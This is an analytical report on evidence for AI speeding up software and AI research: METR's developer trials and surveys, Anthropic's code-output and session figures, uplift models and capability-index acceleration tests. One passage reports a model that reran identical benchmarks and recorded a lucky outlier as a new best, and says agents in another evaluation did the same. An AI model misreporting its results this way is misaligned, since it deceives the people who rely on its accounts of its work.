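Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Later agents had similar trouble. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of their solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench. An autonomous test counts such a solution as a success, even though a developer in a trial would have to spend time finishing it.

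### The trial that began in August 2025

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the outcome and announced a change to the design. The data covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

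| Trial and group | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84× |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22× |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04× |

Both intervals from the later trial include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that AI's effect had changed since early 2025 is somewhat stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 for all 16 developers in the first trial to 0.82 for the ten who returned. If the two trials were independent, the published intervals would imply a fall of roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

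*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 6% speed-up across all participants and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest of the 57 estimates for individual developers was 25%, though this is probably partly due to luck. The 12% figure suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help most, which was a problem for the trial because they also chose which tasks to submit.

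### Missing tasks and missing developers

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. On seven of them AI saves 5% of the time, and on the other three it saves 75%. The trial can only measure the tasks that the developer submits:

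| Tasks held back | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 hours | 14.8 hours | 26% |
| One with a large saving | 18 hours | 14.3 hours | 21% |
| Two with large savings | 16 hours | 13.8 hours | 14% |
| All three | 14 hours | 13.3 hours | 5% |

AI is equally useful in every row, but the measured saving falls from 26% to 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before they are assigned.

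The bias is smaller if only some people behave this way. If four developers in ten held back all three tasks and the others submitted everything, the trial would measure a saving of 19% instead of 26%. METR similarly says that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But METR also lost some developers altogether, because more than before refused to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. After the first trial, one participant had already said that he probably wouldn't take part again for that reason.

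Developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main reason developers declined to take part or withheld tasks, and that the lower pay probably contributed. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the lower rate may have attracted a different group of developers.

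### Timing someone who runs several agents

In the early trial, developers usually worked on a task from start to finish, so their time was fairly easy to report. Agents make this harder. A developer might spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the time saved is 67% when only the developer's 20 minutes on the task count, and zero when the whole hour counts. Participants told METR that it was difficult to report their time when they worked like this.

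Unlike the missing tasks, this problem could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers also said that AI changed the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote, so work done with and without AI wasn't always comparable.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, judging that newer models materially speed up developers, though it calls this kind of trial unreliable. The judgement about speed-up rests partly on interviews and surveys, but the first trial had shown that developers can be very wrong about their own speed.

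### Speed and value in the May 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. To get more out of these self-reports, it asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful respondents' work was with AI. For value, it asked them, among other things, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

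The median speed-up was threefold. The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR gives an example of how AI can speed up tasks without adding value. An academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, where AI makes no difference, and four hours building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours by hand, so the academic has worked 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website. If it is worth about as much as four hours of ordinary work, AI has added no value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff surveys overstate gains for this reason.

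*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. AI raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviewers spent longer on each change and sent more changes back for revision.

METR's survey respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The multiplier rose 54% in the first year and was expected to rise 25% in the second, so the typical respondent wasn't expecting an acceleration. The 1.3 is hard to trust because it refers to the months when METR's trial found that AI made developers slower, while the developers in that trial believed it had made them about 1.25 times as fast. The survey answers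 may reflect people's opinion of AI more than its effect.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of people responded to METR's emails, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

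### Growth between the two trials

The trials indicate that AI went from slowing experienced developers down in early 2025 to probably saving them some time by the end of the year. Two measurements can't show whether that change was gradual or sudden. The later one may also combine results from several generations of models, since companies released new ones after the trial began, so the average would hide a sudden gain from a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had also switched to different tools and become more used to them, so better models may not account for all of the change.

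Gradual improvement in agents can turn a slowdown into a speed-up. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and trying an agent first always takes 20 minutes of prompting and checking. If the agent fails, the developer still needs the full hour.

| Agent's chance of success | Average time with AI | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68 minutes | 0.88× |
| 40% | 56 minutes | 1.07× |
| 60% | 44 minutes | 1.36× |
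| 80% | 32 minutes | 1.88× |

Each 20-point rise in the agent's reliability cuts the average time by 12 minutes. AI starts saving time once the chance of success passes one in three, though the agent itself does not change abruptly at that point. The speed-up in the last column grows by a larger amount with each step, so a company that recorded only that number might report an acceleration.

Repeating the same trial every six months wouldn't reliably measure the speed-up either. METR expects that as AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, so the trials would miss a growing part of the gain. The measured speed-up could then level off while the real one was still rising.

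The results are also a poor guide to machine-learning work. Becker and colleagues thought AI might save much more time on new, small projects, and research code is often new and small. But a researcher who spends most of the day waiting for training runs gains little from writing code faster.

### A fixed task for every participant

METR considered several replacements for its trial design, including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second option would stop people from holding back individual tasks but would probably drive away even more of the developers who rely on AI. METR also studied 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code to see whether the records could give an upper limit on the time saved.

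METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, a task similar to LLM Foundry in RE-Bench. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

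METR chose the tasks in this small pilot, so participants couldn't hold any back. The tasks were also in machine-learning engineering, which makes the pilot more relevant to AI development than either of the larger trials. But it compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

The 1.8 ratio could also reflect a fairly small difference in results. If people with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time to 100 seconds after five hours and only to 98 seconds after eight, a slightly better model could save them three hours by helping them reach 98 seconds after five. A task on which people keep making large gains throughout the day would give a more meaningful ratio. METR could then give the same task to new participants with each new model and build the series that its earlier trials couldn't provide.

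## What AI companies report about their own use of AI

METR's trials lost some of the developers who relied most on AI because they refused to work without it. An AI company can avoid this problem by tracking how much its staff produce from quarter to quarter while doing real AI development. Anthropic published figures of this kind in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. However, such figures have no comparison group working without AI, and the company decides what to count and publish.

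### Code merged per engineer

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and are attributed to Claude in its records. The records have gaps, and ordinary programs generated some of the other lines automatically, so people probably type well under 20%. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

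A share of this kind is a poor measure of productivity. Claude writes the code both for an engineer who dictates a function line by line and for one who describes a whole program in a sentence. The amount of code that each engineer merges is more informative. Anthropic published a chart of it, and Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, gives these values in an analysis from July 2026:

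| Period | Code per engineer per day, relative to 2021–2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | 1× | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 2.5-fold in about a year |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.3-fold in one quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 1.4-fold in one quarter |

Anthropic sees two changes of slope in this series. It dates one to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and the other to 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The line gets steeper both times on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis the 2026 change looks more like a step than a lasting bend. Growth averaged about 26% per quarter over 2025 (2.5-fold for the year), jumped to 132% in the first quarter of 2026, and fell to 38% in the next. One quarter after the jump is very little evidence, though, and the 8× figure may cover only the first half of that quarter.

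The 8× is also a mean. Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is total code divided by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If nine of ten equally productive engineers double their output and the tenth multiplies hers by 62, the mean rises eightfold, although the typical engineer's output has only doubled. The twelve-month rule can also pull the mean down, for example if salespeople start to write a little code.

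If output per engineer is eight times its 2024 level and people wrote the 20% of code not attributed to Claude, each engineer would still be writing about 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, since one employee reports not having written any code for about five months. More likely, Claude or other programs wrote much of the unattributed code, and Claude's true share is well above 80%.

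Anthropic says the 8× figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and the company, though it found the fixes useful, had evidently not thought them worth that much of an engineer's time.

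### Success in coding sessions

Anthropic also sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

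In one of these problems, a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed that a fix worked. This took Claude about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have taken two to three days.

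A session without corrections may still contain mistakes. Engineers who have come to trust Claude may check its work less, which would raise the measured success rate even if the work were no better. The judge is from the same model family as the agent and may miss the same errors. Anthropic also warns that the mix of work changes over time. People may bring harder problems as the models improve, which would make the figures understate progress, or they may learn which problems to avoid, which would make the figures overstate it.

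A rise from 26% to 76% in six months is faster than METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would suggest. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.41 to the log-odds of success at a task of fixed length. At the recent pace, the time horizon doubles one and a half to two times in six months, which would raise a success rate of 26% to around 40%. Performance may improve faster on a narrow set of tasks than on METR's broad one, as it did on RE-Bench. But better tools, and users who had learned how to brief an agent, could have produced part of the gain.

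The OpenAI figures that Naam compared with METR's chart give a time horizon instead, with 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes. Anthropic's 76% is almost the same success rate, but its example is a problem that would take a person two to three days. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended they are, not by length, so many may be short. Anthropic also presumably chose a flattering example.

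The two definitions can also give different trends. If OpenAI's staff respond to a better agent by giving it longer tasks, the success rate may stay the same while the horizon grows. Anthropic's measure would then show no progress. OpenAI's tests based on its employees' past code changes and research obstacles don't resolve this difference, because they measure what a model can do rather than what staff use it for.

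### Staff estimates of their own productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work nobody would have done by hand, such as the website in METR's example.

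Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and METR's trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. The respondents had also spent little time with the model, because the first version for internal use arrived only on 24 February.

In an earlier survey by Anthropic, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work it helped with. A rise from 1.5 to 4 times in well under a year would be very fast, but the gap between the two results is weak evidence of a trend because the earlier survey included product teams and relied on staff who answered an internal invitation.

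Redwood Research objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure meant when Anthropic first reported it. Anthropic had not published the question, the time people spent on it or how far the company itself believed the answer, and outsiders couldn't try the model. Redwood Research distinguishes four things that people call uplift:

| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
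| Serial labour acceleration of 4× | AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast |
| Parallel labour acceleration of 4× | AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many employees of the same kind |
| Current work acceleration of 4× | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | AI does, say, 80% of the work, such as writing 80% of the code |

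Fourfold parallel acceleration is worth much less than fourfold serial acceleration, because four researchers can't divide up an experiment whose steps depend on one another, while one researcher working four times as fast can finish it sooner. Current work acceleration is even weaker evidence, since last week's work may include tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic's survey question falls between these measures. It excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but it doesn't measure whether extra output within a project is worth as much as the rest.

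Redwood Research's own guess was a serial acceleration of about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone, and it had low confidence in both figures. It expected well-informed people at Anthropic to also put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it became convinced that the acceleration was really fourfold, it would shorten its median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years. It recommended questioning people who understand these distinctions, even if they aren't a representative sample of the staff, and preferably having an outside organisation do so.

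The fourfold estimate dates from the first weeks of internal use, and Anthropic's follow-up on other claims from those weeks gives another reason to discount early impressions. Staff had made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major piece of research. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases the credit became less clear once investigators had the full timeline. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

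### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it could, and four others gave it a 50% chance if the company spent three months improving the scaffold. Respondents said the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. They also said it had poor research taste and trouble following instructions.

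Anthropic's records contain examples of these weaknesses. An employee asked the model for a tutorial on moving code from one type of processor to another and found four factual errors in it, even after twice asking for a fact-check. In another case, after the model had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a lucky 7.473-microsecond run as a new best. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval used the same trick.

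Anthropic has used such surveys in its safety decisions. Because most of its automated tests were saturated, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this survey provided little evidence about the risk.

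One fault was that the form's most reassuring answer covered too wide a range. It rated a model able to replace a junior researcher within three months as "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The survey's wording and Anthropic's follow-up may also have biased the answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five what they meant but didn't question the other eleven in the same way. It then reported that no participant believed the model met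 the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

These faults would make a model look less capable, whereas the likely errors in the fourfold estimate make it look more useful, so it would be wrong to discount everything Anthropic's staff report by the same amount. METR agreed with the company that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based that view on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. The later survey on Mythos Preview had a very small sample of eighteen people, and Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations, though it suspected that they would again have lowered the numbers.

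### From code output to research output

Kwa tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone for an opinion. If the average contributor merges eight times as much code, how much more research does the company get done? His starting point is a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)

Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, and "other output" covers reading, thinking, designing experiments and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies code output by *M* and leaves other output unchanged, research output grows by a factor of *M*^*β*. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable. With *M* at 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

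The result depends heavily on that choice. If researchers had spent 70% of their time on code, the same formula would give 4.3, and a third would give 2. Kwa says that a fuller analysis should vary *β*. For the formula to match the staff's own estimate of fourfold with half their time spent on code, AI would also have to double their other output, since (8 × 2)^0.5 is 4.

Kwa then tested how much the answer depends on whether code can stand in for other research work. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A low value means that the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. A high value means that they are like butter and margarine. For each value he worked out what an eightfold rise in code would imply:

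| *σ* | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly depends on whether code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is useless without other work, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. That speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they will code nearly all day, so a modest speed-up is enough. The cancellation is close to perfect only when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which happens to be near Anthropic's 8×.

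Code also varies in importance. AI probably speeds up a throwaway script more than the code for a large training run. Kwa assumed that the speed-up on important code was only the cube root of the speed-up on unimportant code. If researchers had split their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise would mean a 22.6-fold speed-up on unimportant code and a 2.8-fold speed-up on important code, and the uplift would fall to 2.49. Other plausible splits give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

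All these results depend on the assumption that a line of code today is equal to a line from 2024, which is the weakest part of the argument. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check.

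Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of two was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one number. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the code has very little value, Rush argued, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula shows what these corrections do to the uplift:

| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift |
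|---|---|---|
| As good as the old, line for line | 8× | 2.83× |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4× | 2.09× |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.7× | 1.63× |

The figure in the last row is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55×. This is weak confirmation because both rest on judgement, but it shows that Anthropic's code output is compatible with a fairly modest uplift.

Kwa reasonably argues that the rise in output from 2.5× to 8× must come mostly from something other than wordiness, because Claude was already writing most of the code at 2.5× and he has heard that newer models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. His answer on low-value code is weaker. His model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but he admits that coding with AI may simply be more fun than it used to be. One reader replied to Kwa's post that AI lets people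 test more product ideas at lower cost, but they find good ones about as often as before.

The uplift could also be higher. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, with a value above 2 more likely than not. The evidence seems to better support a range of roughly 1.5 to 3. Even the top of that range is well below 8, and the effect on the overall pace of progress would be smaller still.

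### Ability or adoption

Code output can rise because models become more capable or because more people use them. Suppose an engineer who uses agents merges five times as much code as one who doesn't. If the share of engineers using agents goes from 10% to 80%, average output triples, from 1.4 to 4.2 times that of an engineer without agents, even if the model doesn't change.

Code output follows model ability only loosely. From 2021 to 2024, language models improved enormously, from GPT-3 to the first models that could repair real software, yet Anthropic's engineers merged no more code than before. Output started to rise when Claude could run code itself, which required a more reliable model, the Claude Code scaffold, and engineers willing to try it. The engineers may have switched to agents quite suddenly once delegation began to save time, even if reliability had improved gradually. The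 change of slope in 2025 probably reflects all of these factors, and the code counts can't separate them.

First-time adoption is a weaker explanation for the change in early 2026, because Claude already wrote most of the company's code by then. Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because it was available for only the last 36 of the quarter's 90 days. If output had stayed at 2.5× until the model arrived, engineers would have had to average about 10.8× for the rest of the quarter to reach 5.8× overall. They averaged only 8× in the next quarter, when the model was available throughout. Output must therefore have started rising earlier, perhaps because of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 or changes in how people used them.

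Later company records suggest that people who already had the tools used them more heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as each person adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't account for the whole increase. But this doesn't separate the effect of adopting a tool from the effect of better models, because people tend to take up a new tool when a better model has just made it worth using.

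Ability and adoption are also hard to separate in principle, because a more capable model makes heavier use possible. An engineer can run six agents at once only if each can work for a long time without help. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to publish data on people who had already used agents for months, comparing how their output changed when a new model arrived with how it changed while the model stayed the same.

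Code output could also stop rising while models continue to improve. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as staff merge more code, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Wilmers and colleagues found the same bottleneck outside engineering, where employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

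## Whether progress has sped up at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Merging more code doesn't necessarily lead to better models sooner, because slow reviews, scarce computing power or a lack of good ideas can hold back the rest of the work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also track how fast their models improve, each using a capability index that gives every model a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

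The index measures general ability, so it is only indirect evidence of AI's competence at machine-learning work. If AI has become good at that work, the models it helps to build should improve faster. But models can also improve faster because a company hired more people, bought more processors or had an unusually good idea.

### How a capability index works

Two models are hard to compare if they took different tests. Examiners have the same problem with pupils who sat different papers, and they solve it with a method called item response theory. Applied to AI, the method gives each model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

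expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If a second model was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability is 150, and it should score 88% on the easier one. This method works as long as enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks.

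The method becomes imprecise when all the benchmarks are too easy. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 130, a model rated 180 should score 99.3% and one rated 190 should score 99.8%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference.

Ho and colleagues described this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI uses it for its public Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic made its own version, the AECI, in spring 2026. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also found that most of its benchmarks were below the level of its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's score had wide error bars.

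Equal gains on the index mean equal changes in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. This is a convention, and Lewis's objection that no scale has equal units of AI ability applies to it too. When someone says that the pace of progress has doubled, they mean that the score on this scale is rising twice as fast.

### Testing for a bend

To look for a change in the rate of progress, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and keeps only the models that set a new record. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after it, and divides the slopes:

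slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that a year's worth of earlier progress now takes six months.

For Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
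| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The range is wide because both ratios depend on one jump. In its later report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. At the old rate, those 5.8 points would have taken about five months (5.8 / 13.6 of a year).

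If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line, Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6 after 61 days, a gain of 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. Measured from Opus 4.5, the gain was 10.8 points in 134 days, or 29 points a year, 2.2 times the old rate. The second rate is lower because it spreads the same excess over the trend across more than twice as many days.

With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the second line is fitted to only two models, one of them with wide error bars. Anthropic tried leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every model had looked like a break in the trend at release. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

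### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview

Anthropic concluded that the speedup was real but that AI hadn't caused it. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models of the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic considers these interviews its most direct evidence, but it didn't publish the details and showed more of them only to outside reviewers.

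It also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building the model, and any help from AI in that work came from earlier models. If Mythos Preview itself speeds up research, the effect will appear only in the scores of its successors, so this kind of test can detect AI-driven acceleration only after the next generation of models is finished.

### A step or a bend in 2026

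Mythos Preview may have been a one-time gain from a larger kind of model. The best evidence for this is that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored only about one point above the earlier trend, or less than a month of progress. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size, and suggested that Anthropic had probably also waited longer than usual before evaluating it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

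The next releases were consistent with this interpretation. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5's ability at automated AI research was on the expected trend.

But Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing one Opus model with another removes the effect of size, and learning to train larger models that work is part of an AI company's job. The slope test also counts only models that set a record, so smaller models that fall on the old trend line can't lower the ratio. Only later record-setting models can show whether growth has returned to its old rate.

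According to the bend reading, Mythos Preview was an early sign of lasting faster growth. The two readings imply quite different scores for October 2026. If there was only a step of 5.8 points, the best model should still be about 5.8 points above the old line. If growth has instead been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the best model should be about 12 points above it (0.9 × 13.6).

A one-time jump in scores can also look like a moderate, lasting increase in the growth rate. A 5.8-point jump in the middle of a year raises that year's gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old rate. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would have a slope about 1.6 times the old rate, because the jump raises only the scores in the second half. A slope ratio of about 1.5 therefore doesn't prove that growth has sped up permanently.

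### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside investigation so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

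METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. These are its main estimates from the AECI:

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
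| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

The confidence interval excludes a constant rate, but it covers only the uncertainty within one method. The range across methods starts at 1.1, so someone who made other defensible choices could find almost no acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, in which case both figures could be right.

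Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how well scores on them reflect wider usefulness. Epoch AI's own work is less well specified, and recent models still fell short of the standard for employees when doing it.

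### Unreleased models and hidden evidence

The unreleased models provide later data points that can distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after. He argues that the internal models rule this out because they continue to improve faster than the old rate. Including them raised the slope ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic publication.

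The size of that increase depends on whether METR dated old and new models in the same way. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If METR dated the older models by release and the newest ones by when staff first got them, the last year contains about six extra weeks of progress. That alone would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9 (1.7 × 58 / 52). Whatever the exact ratio, several internal models in a row above the old trend line would still be good evidence against a single step.

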